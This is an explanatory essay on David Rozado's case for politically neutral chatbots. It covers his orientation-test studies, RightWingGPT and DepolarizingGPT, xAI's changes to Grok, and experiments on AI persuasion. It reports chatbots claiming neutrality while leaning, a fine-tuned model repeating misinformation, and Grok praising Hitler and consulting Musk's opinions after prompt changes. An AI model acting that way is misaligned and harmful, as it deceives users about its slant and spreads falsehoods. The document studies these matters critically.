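# David Rozado's argument that AI systems should be politically neutral

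## The first case for politically neutral chatbots, 2022 to early 2023

David Rozado, a data scientist in New Zealand, argues that AI systems should be politically neutral. He thinks a chatbot should state the facts plainly where evidence settles a question, but should take no side on questions of value that divide the public and instead present the legitimate views in balance. He first made this argument in December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He developed it fully in March 2023, first in a journal paper, *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023), and twelve days later in *Danger in the Machine* (2023), a policy brief for the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York.

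Rozado received his doctorate in computer science from the Autonomous University of Madrid in 2011, and was an associate professor at the New Zealand Institute of Skills and Technology when he wrote both texts. He is also an honorary research fellow at the University of Buckingham in England. According to the university's profile page, *Mr David Rozado*, he uses computational tools to study institutions and bias in AI.

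His interest in political bias is older than ChatGPT. In *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models* (2020), he examined word embeddings, an earlier language technology that represents each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar numbers. In each of seven widely used sets of embeddings, he drew a line from words for conservatives to words for liberals and checked where about 3,600 positive and negative words fell along it. In all seven, the negative words tended towards the conservative end. He also reviewed 28 earlier papers on bias in word embeddings and found that 26 mentioned gender and none mentioned political orientation. In *Q+A*, an interview with Shelby Kearns for Campus Reform, a conservative news site about American universities, he said that researchers had paid little attention to political bias even though people could use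 such systems to shape how others see the world, so testing ChatGPT was "an obvious next step".

### How a chatbot can come to lean

ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. OpenAI described the training in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), a blog post of 16 February that responded to complaints about bias. The model first learned to predict the next word in internet text. This produced a base model, which can only continue the text it is given. OpenAI then fine-tuned it, training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to change how it answers. Human reviewers rated possible answers under the company's guidelines, and the model generalised from those ratings to new questions.

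A political lean is a consistent tilt in a model's answers towards one side of politics, as measured by a stated method. It could come from the text the model is trained on or from the reviewers who later help train it. Rozado thought the text was the more likely source. In *Where Does ChatGPT Fall on the Political Compass?* (2022), an essay for the libertarian magazine Reason, he reasoned that much of the training text probably comes from news outlets, universities and social media, and that most people who work in those institutions lean left. He also relayed a suggestion from the AI researcher Álvaro Barbero Jiménez that the reviewers might not have resembled the wider society and might have taught the model their own preferences. By March 2023 he had added OpenAI's instructions to the reviewers, its design choices and its filters as possible sources. He did not claim to know which was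 responsible, and told Kearns that nobody outside OpenAI could know because the company had not published the details.

### The fifteen tests

Rozado used political orientation tests, which are questionnaires that place respondents on a political scale. A typical item asks how far the respondent agrees with a statement such as "The freer the market, the freer the people". He began with four of these tests in the first week of December 2022, and all four placed ChatGPT on the left. Its answers varied slightly. A reporter for UnHerd (2022) got "Strongly disagree" in response to the free-market statement, where Rozado had got "Disagree".

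Two weeks later he repeated the four tests and the results had drifted towards the centre. Three of the four had moved according to his newsletter, but only two according to the March paper. "I appreciate the system striving for neutrality", he wrote in the newsletter, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias*, and he praised its attempts to argue both sides of an issue. His approval shows that he wanted a chatbot to give arguments for each position rather than an equal number of left-wing and right-wing verdicts.

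The larger study followed in January. Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 tests by hand, 14 in English and one in Spanish. He often added "please choose one of the following" before the list of answers to get it to take a stance, then entered its replies in the online version of each test. For 14 of the tests, he used the ChatGPT version of 9 January 2023. That version refused to answer some questions in the other test, a Pew Research Center quiz, so he used a complete set of answers from mid-December. He published the full record in *Responses of ChatGPT to 15 political orientation tests* (2023).

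Fourteen of the 15 tests placed ChatGPT left of centre, and the other, the Nolan Test, rated it a moderate. The Political Compass put it in the left-libertarian quadrant, and the Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Its answers were against the death penalty and for abortion, a minimum wage, more immigration and higher taxes on the wealthy. Yet when Rozado asked ChatGPT directly about its politics, it mostly replied that it had none and aimed only to give neutral, factual information. It sometimes said that its training text might contain biases.

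These results agree with each other and with those of German researchers, who put 630 political statements to ChatGPT at about the same time and found, according to The Decoder, a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian ideology". But the 15 tests are not all independent, since six come from one website, IDRlabs, and one of those is the Spanish counterpart of another. Rozado conceded that political orientation is hard to define, that such tests may not measure it reliably, and that they may miss views outside the mainstream. He could retake tests only by hand, and found mild variation when he did. Asking the model to choose an answer shows which way it leans under pressure, but not how often the same lean would appear when somebody asks for help with an essay on tax, a question that was later disputed in its own right. For the argument that follows, Rozado needs to show only that ChatGPT took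 sides on contested questions, and the published answers are enough for that.

### The argument

A lean is not yet a fault. Newspapers lean, and few people think that they must all stop. To get from the test results to a rule, Rozado needs further premises, and both March texts contain them, though not in this order:

1. Chatbots will become a main gateway to knowledge, and will therefore have great influence over how people see the world.
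2. Many of the answers that ChatGPT gives to political questions are value judgments.
3. Evidence cannot settle value judgments.
4. A system that serves the whole public should not favour one lawful view over another where evidence gives no ground for doing so.
5. Therefore such a system should not take sides on these questions, and should give its users the facts and a balanced account of the arguments.

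Rozado's first premise was that successors of ChatGPT would replace Google's search engine and become everyday assistants, "gateways to the accumulated body of human knowledge". He warned that this could lead to misinformation, manipulation of democratic institutions and what he called societal control. In the interview with Kearns, he said it would be technically possible to tune these systems to hold people's attention and even to try to steer their behaviour, and that powerful people and institutions would want to use them that way. This premise explains why a political lean matters more in a chatbot than in a columnist, who is one voice among many. In early 2023 he supported it with the expected size of the audience and cited no measurements of whether chatbots change minds. Experiments on that question came later.

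The second and third premises depend on a distinction between empirical and normative questions. Evidence can settle an empirical question, such as whether vaccines cause autism. A normative question asks what is good or what ought to be done, and evidence alone cannot settle it. Rozado's example is whether the death penalty is justified. Criminologists can study whether executions deter murder, but a person who accepted every finding could still hold that the state may never kill, or that some crimes deserve death regardless of deterrence. *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* refers to issues that science cannot "conclusively adjudicate holistically", presumably because science may settle parts of an issue without settling the whole.

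Some of ChatGPT's answers mix factual claims with value judgments. Rozado listed, for example, the claims that corporations exploit developing countries and that white people benefit from privilege. A researcher could check much of each claim, but each also depends on a judgment about what counts as exploitation or privilege. Test scores combine all such answers, so we can't tell from the left-leaning results in 14 of 15 tests how much of the lean came from pure value judgments. Rozado's wording allows for this, since he wrote that "many" of the viewpoints rested on "largely normative" questions, which is easier to defend than the claim that all of them did.

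The fourth premise is the argument's main moral claim. Someone could accept the first three and still want a chatbot to argue for the best values its makers can find, perhaps all the more because so many people will listen to it. Rozado appealed to inclusion in response. He observed that many of ChatGPT's answers will feel correct to large parts of the population but that other people do not share those views, and he argued that a public-facing model should include everyone whose views are legal. His point is about how a shared service should treat its users, and he did not argue that all values are equally good. The same point would apply to a chatbot that leaned right.

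He also thought neutrality could bring benefits beyond avoiding harm. In a post from late December 2022, quoted in Campus Reform's *Research inconclusive on whether new chatbot is biased against conservatives*, he wrote that assistants offering the best arguments on contested topics could "defuse polarization" and help people seek truth. In the brief, he again argued that such systems could "stretch the minds of their users" and show them their blind spots, and he predicted that partisan chatbots would have the opposite effect.

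### The rule and its qualifications

The rule allows a chatbot to answer empirical questions bluntly. It may say that vaccines do not cause autism, because the available evidence does not support the claim that they do, and it need not balance this with the opposing view. On normative questions, it should avoid taking sides. Rozado's examples in the paper are whether abortion, the traditional family, immigration, a constitutional monarchy, gender roles and the death penalty are desirable or morally justified. The chatbot should ideally present balanced arguments for all legitimate viewpoints on such questions, so refusing to discuss abortion would also fall short of his ideal.

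He hedged the rule from the start, and the hedges do different jobs:

- **"Largely" and "most".** The paper asks for neutrality on "largely normative" questions, which brings in issues that mix facts with values. In *Danger in the Machine* the same word loosens the duty itself: systems should "largely remain neutral" on "most" normative questions.
- **"Lawful", "legal" or "legitimate" views.** Balance does not extend to every opinion that somebody holds. The Reason essay speaks of lawful opinions, the paper of legal and of legitimate ones, and the brief of legitimate ones.
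- **"Justified exceptions".** The paper says that the rule holds "in general and perhaps with some justified exceptions".
- **The duty to declare.** If a system does favour a view that evidence cannot establish, it should say openly that it is making a value judgment and give its reasons.

Rozado used "legal" and "legitimate" side by side without defining either, and he named no exceptions. The words are not synonyms. It is legal in many countries to hold that women should not vote, but few people would want a chatbot to present that as one of two respectable positions. Whoever runs the chatbot has to decide which views are legitimate and which exceptions to make, and critics later focused on this problem. The duty to declare makes the rule more practical than a flat ban, because developers know what to do when neutrality fails or an exception applies.

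The qualifications are also inconsistent. When the brief gives its examples, it says that AI systems "should not" take stances on such issues, while the matching sentence in the paper includes the word "mostly". The paper is more careful, and it is the fairer text to judge Rozado by.

### Claiming neutrality while leaning

Rozado considers it a separate wrong for a chatbot to claim neutrality while giving politically slanted answers, and he seems surer of this than of the view that chatbots should be neutral. In the Reason essay, he writes that AI systems should "probably" strive for neutrality, but that they "certainly shouldn't pretend" to be neutral while displaying a clear bias. Both March texts repeat the complaint.

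The two faults can occur separately. A chatbot that announced a socialist or conservative outlook and argued from it would break the rule of neutrality without deceiving anyone. ChatGPT, as Rozado found it in January 2023, had both faults. Beyond pointing to its power to shape perceptions, he did not explain why the false claim makes matters worse, but the reason is easy to infer. Readers who know where a source stands can discount what it tells them. If they are assured that it is neutral, they may stop doing so, especially if they have no other way to check. The complaint about the false claim also needs less support than the rule, because it does not depend on the fourth premise. Even a reader who thinks that chatbots should promote good values can agree that they should not do so while claiming to be neutral.

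### The remedies of 2023

The paper proposes filters that would flag normative questions and guide the chatbot towards a neutral answer or a range of views. It also suggests that OpenAI recruit reviewers from across the political spectrum and have a similarly mixed group vet the instructions those reviewers follow. It proposes no changes to the training text, although Rozado had called that the most likely source of the political lean. The omission makes some sense, because a company can use fine-tuning to choose how its model behaves, whatever the model learned from the internet. The filters are the least straightforward proposal, because someone must first decide which questions count as normative.

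Rozado told Kearns that companies with widely used AI systems should let independent experts audit them for political and other biases, and examine the architecture, filters and training data to find the causes. The brief suggests a lighter version, with external institutions publishing "report cards" that score popular systems for bias.

The brief also examined OpenAI's moderation filter, a separate model that flags hateful text, and found that the filter flagged the same insult more often when it was aimed at women rather than men, or at liberals rather than conservatives. The filter often gave more protection to groups that the left regards as disadvantaged, but it gave little to the elderly or the poor.

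The Manhattan Institute framed Rozado's argument in more partisan terms than he had. In its press release, *New Report Finds Bias in ChatGPT* (2023), it warned that the Biden administration's equity efforts could embed political bias in federal agencies' AI systems, a point that appears nowhere in the brief. Rozado's case for neutrality reached the public largely through libertarian and conservative outlets, which is a reason to examine the evidence closely but does not count against the premises. The journal paper had no outside funding.

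In its February post, OpenAI said its guidelines told reviewers not to favour any political group, and it called any biases that emerged anyway "bugs, not features". It promised clearer instructions on controversial topics and said it was working to share demographic information about its reviewers and exploring outside audits. OpenAI and Rozado largely shared these aims but disagreed about whether ChatGPT had met them. They also disagreed about customisation. OpenAI planned to let users define their own AI's values within broad bounds, though it conceded that an extreme version would produce systems that "mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". Rozado thought politically customised chatbots were dangerous, and he had already built one, RightWingGPT, to show how easily it could be done.

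## RightWingGPT, DepolarizingGPT and Elon Musk's response, 2023 to 2025

Rozado described RightWingGPT in a February 2023 essay, less than three months after ChatGPT's release. He wanted a model that leaned right roughly as far as ChatGPT leaned left. He started from Davinci, a language model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family that shares a recent ancestor with ChatGPT, and fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service for outside developers.

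Rozado first collected right-leaning answers by hand. Of these, 354 answered questions from political orientation tests, and the rest were longer replies to open questions about politics. He drew some from views common among Republican voters and others from conservative thinkers such as Thomas Sowell, Milton Friedman and Roger Scruton. Another OpenAI model then reworded the material into many versions of each example. His March brief gives 224 long replies, while the February essay, as quoted in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*, gives 489. The brief is later and more formal, so 224 is probably the better figure, but only the essay gives the size of the enlarged set, 5,282 pairs of questions and answers. On either count, the set was very small for a language model.

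The computing for RightWingGPT cost less than $300, including trial runs and testing. That excludes Rozado's time and the far larger amount OpenAI spent training Davinci. He said he could not afford to host the finished model for the public.

Rozado chose RightWingGPT's views to mirror ChatGPT's. The Political Compass plots economic views from left to right and social views from libertarian at the bottom to authoritarian at the top. ChatGPT was at the bottom left, so he aimed for the top right. He explained, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT*, that the two models would roughly overlap if you folded the chart along its diagonal. RightWingGPT therefore favoured the traditional family, low taxes, a strong military and patriotism, and accepted some loss of civil liberties in exchange for protection from crime and terrorism.

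RightWingGPT consistently scored right of centre on political orientation tests that Rozado had kept out of the training set. If it had trained on those tests, it could have scored that way just by repeating the answers. But different tests cover much the same issues, so the model's long conversations are better evidence that the lean had spread beyond the training examples. Everyone Rozado invited to a private demonstration agreed that it leaned right.

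Rozado also let The New York Times try RightWingGPT. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Researcher Builds 'RightWingGPT' To Highlight Potential Bias In AI Systems*, the model praised free markets, played down the consequences of climate change and repeated misinformation when asked about right-wing conspiracy theories. So it broke both halves of Rozado's rule, by taking sides on values and getting facts wrong. The fine-tuning may not explain all of the false statements, because models of that generation often made them without any political training.

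### The prediction of polarisation

Kearns reported that Rozado built the model to illustrate "that politically aligned AI systems are dangerous". His reasoning, in the brief, runs as follows:

1. Almost anyone can turn an existing language model into a partisan chatbot at little cost.
2. People who want to hear their own views confirmed will choose a chatbot that agrees with them, and people who dislike its politics will move to a friendlier one.
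3. Each group will then hear mostly its own side, and society will become more polarised.

He told The New York Times that the result could be "information bubbles on steroids", because people might come to trust such chatbots as the final word on what is true.

RightWingGPT supports only the first step. Nobody had to choose between it and ChatGPT, and Rozado did not measure whether using it changed anyone's opinions. Other developers, however, soon built partisan chatbots. In May 2023 the makers of a conservative web browser launched GIPPR, which ran on OpenAI's technology. Fox Business' *New conservative AI chatbot drops, named after President Reagan* reported that GIPPR had been trained to act like a conservative.

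But a partisan label doesn't guarantee partisan answers. By August 2025 Donald Trump's platform Truth Social had its own chatbot, and Newstalk ZB's *Too woke for them* described the chatbot contradicting him on tariffs. Rozado showed that a careful researcher could shift a model's political leaning cheaply, but he didn't show that every company that tries will succeed.

There is also some evidence against the second step. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer had more than 10,000 Americans rate chatbots' answers to political questions. The raters trusted neutrally worded answers more and said they would be more likely to use a model that gave them. This weakens the prediction but doesn't refute it, because people who say this in a survey may still choose a chatbot that flatters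 them. The finding also gives companies a commercial reason to adopt Rozado's rule.

In a January 2025 report for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado repeated the prediction as one half of a dilemma. If AI systems lean in different directions, he argued, people may sort themselves by politics. If most systems share one lean, society may become more uniform in its views, or may split into people who trust AI and people who don't. Neutral systems would avoid both outcomes, which makes the case for them stronger than it was in 2023, when he mainly warned about political sorting.

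### Three answers to every prompt

The economist Tyler Cowen spread the news of RightWingGPT early, quoting the February essay on his blog Marginal Revolution and adding, "Told you people that this was coming." The New York Times published its article in March, and Wired and Fox News also covered Rozado's work. Steve McIntosh, a political philosopher who co-founded a think tank called the Institute for Cultural Evolution, read about it and proposed to Rozado that they build something to reduce polarisation.

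The result was DepolarizingGPT, a free chatbot that gives three answers to every prompt: one from the left, one from the right and one that tries to integrate the two. A separately fine-tuned model writes each answer. Rozado described the training in *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024). All three models started from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer OpenAI model than Davinci, and he trained them on published writing and synthetic answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo itself. The training data sizes below are in snippets of text and in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

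| Model | Main published sources | Snippets | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftWingGPT | The Atlantic, The New Yorker, Bill McKibben, Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
| RightWingGPT | National Review, The American Conservative, Roger Scruton, Thomas Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | Institute for Cultural Evolution, McIntosh's book *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

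This RightWingGPT is a different model from the February 2023 version and was trained on far more text, but Rozado wrote that the fine-tuning still needed only modest computing power. On the political orientation tests, LeftWingGPT moved left, RightWingGPT moved right and DepolarizingGPT scored near the centre.

A score near the centre does not make a model neutral, however. Rozado pointed out that a model can get such a score by giving left-wing and right-wing answers that cancel out, or by giving moderate answers throughout, and he thought DepolarizingGPT did the latter. Under his rule, a chatbot should take no side on questions such as immigration, and a moderate answer still takes a position.

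The third answer also reflects a particular philosophy. In *How artificial intelligence can be used to reduce polarization*, Rozado and McIntosh say that it should go beyond compromise and reach a "higher ground". They trained the system to produce this answer with the institute's method of combining progressive, modernist and traditional values, which the institute also uses to write its policy proposals. Many people would reject that method, including anyone who thinks one side of a dispute is simply right. Rozado and McIntosh admit that some answers fall short of their aim.

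The left and right answers fit the rule better, since they give users opposing arguments on a contested question, but someone still had to decide which arguments to include. Rozado told Fox News that they "avoided sources with deranged viewpoints", and McIntosh spoke of a "responsible" left and right. These words are used to separate acceptable views from unacceptable ones, as "legitimate" is in Rozado's rule, and they are no better defined. Giving three answers to every prompt also conflicts with Rozado's rule on empirical questions, which calls for one answer.

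Rozado and McIntosh also write that bias "always exists". If that is literally true, no chatbot can be neutral and the rule can only be a goal. Rozado's rule already allowed for this by asking a system that favours a view to declare it. DepolarizingGPT declares its left and right answers, but the "integrating" label is less transparent because it doesn't show that the answer comes from one institute's philosophy. McIntosh writes in *Announcing an Update to DepolarizingGPT The 3-Answer Political AI Chatbot* that a later update moved that answer to GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model.

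### Musk's promise

Elon Musk, who owns the social network X, was complaining about ChatGPT's politics by February 2023. The Daily Beast's *Why 'Woke' Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields* describes his call that month for "BasedAI", which was not a reply to Rozado. In March he founded the AI company xAI, and in April he said it would build "a maximum truth-seeking AI". xAI's chatbot, Grok, reached paying users of X on 8 December 2023.

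Rozado posted a chart the same day showing Grok in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, like ChatGPT but further left. Business Insider's *Elon Musk vows to change his AI chatbot* (2023) records Musk's reply that the chart "exaggerates the situation" and his promise of "immediate action" to bring Grok "closer to politically neutral". In a second reply, Musk called some of the test's questions "outright ridiculous" and said that many lacked nuance. Igor Babuschkin of xAI had contacted Rozado within minutes to ask about his methods, and Rozado publicly praised the team.

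Oremus reported in The Washington Post (*Elon Musk promised an anti-'woke' chatbot. It's not going as planned*) that Rozado conceded the chart Musk had criticized placed Grok further left than some of his other tests did. Rozado did not withdraw the broader finding. Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023) quotes him saying it was clear that Grok's answers to political questions "tend to often be left of center". He and Musk gave similar explanations. Rozado thought that Grok and ChatGPT had probably learned from similar internet text, and Musk complained that the internet was "overrun with woke nonsense".

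Musk did not say what he meant by neutral, and the complaints he was getting from the right show why he needed to. An anti-vaccine influencer objected that Grok had called the link between vaccines and autism a debunked myth. That answer was correct under Rozado's rule. Another user objected that Grok had answered "yes" when asked whether trans women are real women. That question depends partly on values and definitions, so under the rule Grok should have set out the competing views. To satisfy both complaints, Grok would have had to give a false answer about vaccines and an equally one-sided "no" about trans women.

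The promised shift was slow to appear. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* noted that Grok still came out left of centre in the audit of 24 models that Rozado ran that winter. In February 2025 Musk promoted Grok 3 as "based", slang for speaking the truth without caring what others think. Axios' *Musk's "based" Grok 3 takes the middle of the road* (2025) found that it answered controversial questions much as its rivals did, though it was sometimes more likely to give both sides.

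In April 2025 Rozado ran four political orientation tests on the latest models. They still leaned left, but Grok 3 was closest to the centre on average, which is the best evidence that xAI had partly kept Musk's promise. Rozado warned that such tests are only one way to examine a model's politics. Hall and his colleagues' raters, by contrast, judged the answers of xAI's models to be the second most left-leaning among those of eight companies. Both results may be right, because choosing an option in a quiz is a different task from writing a paragraph for a reader. In May, Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that Musk had shared research placing Grok closer to the centre than its rivals, but did not name the researcher.

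### How xAI changed Grok's answers

Rozado needed a training set to shift a model's politics, but xAI could do it by changing a few sentences in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation. Such changes take effect at once. In February 2025 users found that the prompt had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Trump as spreaders of misinformation. In May an unauthorised change led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI reversed both changes, and after the second it said it would publish its prompts.

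The changes to Grok that summer were official. In June Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it answered that right-wing violence in the United States tends to be deadlier. By 6 July xAI had instructed it to give "politically incorrect" answers and to assume that some information from the media was biased, according to Fortune (2025). Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI apologised and withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction for about a week. Musk also promised to "fix" an answer that named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. The new answer named low fertility rates, which was Musk's own view, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

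The New York Times tested the effect of xAI's instructions by asking Grok 41 political questions under the different prompts the company had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. The questions came from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July more than half of the answers had moved right, especially those about government and the economy. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). So xAI could shift Grok's answers but not control them precisely. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, made the same point in Francis's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*, observing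 that Grok still criticised Musk every day.

If Grok started out on the left, as Rozado's tests suggest, some of these shifts to the right may have brought it nearer the centre. The Times found that a version of Grok sold to businesses without the instructions gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. But Rozado's tests place ChatGPT and Gemini left of centre, so he and the Times would disagree about what counts as neutral.

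When the Times asked Grok whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, its answer changed because its instructions had changed. It declined to answer under the May prompt and blamed the left under the July one. The numbers of incidents and deaths are both empirical matters, and a chatbot following Rozado's rule would report the evidence on each. Around the same time, Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, observed that Grok 4, the next version, was searching X for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. A chatbot that consults its owner's views on abortion before answering a question about abortion is not neutral under any reasonable definition.

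The economist Paul Krugman went further in *The Road to MechaHitler*, arguing that what Musk calls political correctness is often a reasonable description of reality, and that xAI could in effect move Grok to the right only by getting it to accept conspiracy theories. His argument is fair for the vaccine complaints, but it fails for questions about values, where a chatbot can give the conservative case for lower taxes or stricter immigration limits without saying anything false. Rozado's distinction between facts and values separates the complaints that xAI should have acted on from those it should have ignored.

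Musk has since praised Grok for something close to the opposite of neutrality. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) reports that in early 2026 he promoted Grok 4.20 as the only AI that "doesn't equivocate" when asked whether America is on stolen land. Grok answered no, ChatGPT and Claude answered yes, and Gemini called the answer complex. Users also compared the chatbots' answers on whether Trump was right to authorise an attack on Iran. Grok answered yes, ChatGPT answered no, and Claude and Gemini called the matter too nuanced for a yes or no. Both one-word answers would break Rozado's rule, and Claude and Gemini would need to go on to set out the arguments.

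## The warning about public opinion and the dispute over measurement, 2024 to 2026

Rozado's case for neutrality assumes that chatbots will shape what people think, and by January 2025 he had developed that assumption into a fuller warning. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, he wrote that language models were beginning to displace search engines and Wikipedia, so the assumptions built into them might have an outsized influence on society.

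In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), Rozado warned that a political lean shared by AI systems could make views more uniform or divide the public over AI. He argued that a society with a narrower range of views has fewer ideas to draw on when it faces a hard problem, and that people who distrust AI may come to see it as a tool of manipulation. He also worried about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as web browsers and databases, because a lean in the underlying model could affect what an agent does as well as what it writes.

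People have begun to ask chatbots about politics. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University, cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of American adults had used AI for election information, depending on the wording of the question. Rozado measured models' political lean but not its effect on users, which other researchers have tested.

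### Whether chatbots change minds

A chatbot can change people's minds if someone instructs it to. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the UK for three experiments with 19 language models. They told each model to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues, then compared the participants' views with those of people who had no such conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the leading models moved opinion by about 9 to 12 percentage points. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

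A conversation was also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which supports Rozado's view that a slanted chatbot matters more than a slanted columnist. The developer's choices had a large effect on persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, the same size but fine-tuned differently, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the gain the researchers predicted from training a model with a hundred times as much computing power. The models were most persuasive when they gave many facts and claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

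Hause Lin and colleagues found smaller effects on voters' views of candidates. According to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. PsyPost reported that about a third of the shift remained weeks later, and that experiments in Canada and Poland gave similar results. But Nature Asia (2025) cautioned that the participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign could differ.

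Changing people's opinions may not change their behaviour either. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots could get people to act, but saw no sign that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most.

In all of these experiments the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. Rozado's warning is mainly about a chatbot that is only trying to help and leans anyway. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested the two situations side by side. They asked 1,523 Americans about gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic they picked the models that leaned furthest left and furthest right on it, and randomly assigned each participant to one of these conditions:

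- a three-minute conversation with a model under instructions to argue for one side;
- the same with a model that they told only to stay on topic and behave naturally;
- the same with a model that they told to present both sides;
- no conversation at all.

Conversations with a model instructed to take a side moved people 10.6 percentage points further towards that side than natural conversations did. Neither the natural conversations (the estimate was −0.2 points) nor the balanced ones had a detectable effect.

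This is the most direct test of Rozado's warning so far, and it counts against the idea that an ordinary chat with a politically leaning model shifts people's politics. It isn't conclusive, because the researchers measured opinions only once, right after a single short conversation, and could have missed a shift of about a point. They acknowledge that small effects might build up in people who repeatedly use the same assistant. None of these studies tested whether chatbots narrow the range of views in a society, divide the public over whether to trust AI, or lean politically when they act as agents.

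The results do support another of Rozado's worries. In 2023, he warned that powerful people could use chatbots to steer the public. Participants who talked to a steered model saw only an ordinary chat box. A company could similarly steer its chatbot with a few sentences in a system prompt, as xAI's changes to Grok suggest.

The natural conversations ended on the side of the model's measured lean only half the time, compared with 60% for the steered ones. Perhaps the models had little effect in natural conversations because they hardly leaned while chatting, even though they had leaned clearly when answering survey questions. If so, the experiment is better evidence about whether questionnaires are a good way to find a lean than about what a visible lean would do.

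### From questionnaires to ordinary text

Rozado's largest questionnaire study covered 24 conversational models. Between December 2023 and January 2024, he gave each model 11 political orientation tests, ten times each, for a total of 2,640 runs. Most of the tests placed most of the models left of centre. The Nolan Test was again the exception, rating most of them as centrist.

*Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, a 2023 essay about another team's study, had already criticized this way of testing. Its authors put 62 political statements to ChatGPT directly. The GPT-4 version declined to give an opinion on 84% of them, and the GPT-3.5 version on 53%. When they made the models pick from a list of answers, both gave a direct response about 80% of the time. The essay agrees with Rozado that chatbots should not express personal political opinions, but argues that multiple-choice answers have little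 practical significance because people don't use chatbots that way.

Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) that models answered the Political Compass test differently when they were not forced to choose an option. The answers also depended on how the researchers forced the choice and worded the statements, and they changed again when the models could reply at length. A score on the test may therefore reflect the procedure more than the model.

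Rozado replied that his results were stable. For each model and test, he divided the spread of the scores across ten retakes by their average. The median of this ratio was 8.03% across all models and tests and 6.7% for the conversational models alone, even though he had randomly varied the wording around each question. He had also rerun the study without the closing instruction to choose an answer, and the conversational models scored much the same but failed to give a usable answer more often.

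This consistency is a good answer to the charge that the scores are random, but it doesn't show that they represent ordinary use. Rozado's final scores also leave out refusals, which are some of the most relevant behaviour because a model that refuses isn't taking a side. When a model declined to choose, his software asked again, up to ten times. GPT-4 gave no valid answer on about a third of attempts, mostly because it said it had no political preferences.

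Rozado conceded the point about ordinary use. In the January 2025 report he wrote that forcing a choice "does not accurately reflect typical users' interactions with AI systems". He had already moved towards longer answers in a 2024 report on Europe for the Centre for Policy Studies, a British think tank, where he examined models' policy recommendations for the EU and the UK and their descriptions of European politicians, and again found a lean to the left. The 2025 report covered 20 conversational models and combined four methods:

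- **Word choice.** He compared the models' text with 2,000 two-word phrases that mark out Democrats or Republicans in Congress, such as "gun violence" and "balanced budget".
- **Policy advice.** He asked for recommendations on 27 topics for the United States, and had another language model label them as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- **Sentiment.** He asked for comments on 290 politicians, judges and journalists, and had the same model rate how positive they were.
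- **Orientation tests.** He kept three of the questionnaires.

The conversational models leaned left on all four methods. That agreement matters more than any single score, because three of the methods don't depend on a forced choice. But each method has a weakness, so the averages are better evidence of the lean's direction than of its size. Rozado suggested that Democratic phrases might be more common in everyday English, which would make any ordinary writer look like a Democrat. Warmer comments about one party's politicians could partly reflect what those politicians have done. And an OpenAI model did the labelling for two of the methods, so any lean it has could have affected both.

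Rozado wrote that a model's political lean need not be deliberate, since the people who rate its answers may follow the norms around them or guess at what their employer wants. He also found a slight lean to the left in base models, but called its source an open question. News articles, academic papers and Wikipedia probably make up only a small part of the training text, so the politics of the people who write them may not explain much of the lean.

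Aldahoul and colleagues later compared base and fine-tuned versions of three families of models on survey questions. The base versions were mostly near the political centre, while the fine-tuned versions were all further left, close to the average strong Democrat. This suggests that fine-tuning is the main source of the left lean. But base models are hard to question, and the team dropped a fourth family because its base version always picked whichever answer came first.

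They also came closer to ordinary use than Rozado had, by taking real political questions from a collection of ChatGPT conversations and putting them to five other models. Three language models judged the answers to 883 of these questions, and rated 80.8% of ChatGPT's original answers as neutral, 12.8% as liberal and 6.5% as conservative. The other five models also gave more liberal answers than conservative ones, by between 7.1 points for Grok 4.1 Fast and 23.5 for Mistral Large 3. The judges often disagreed, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the lean seems to exist outside questionnaires, though most answers to real questions don't show it.

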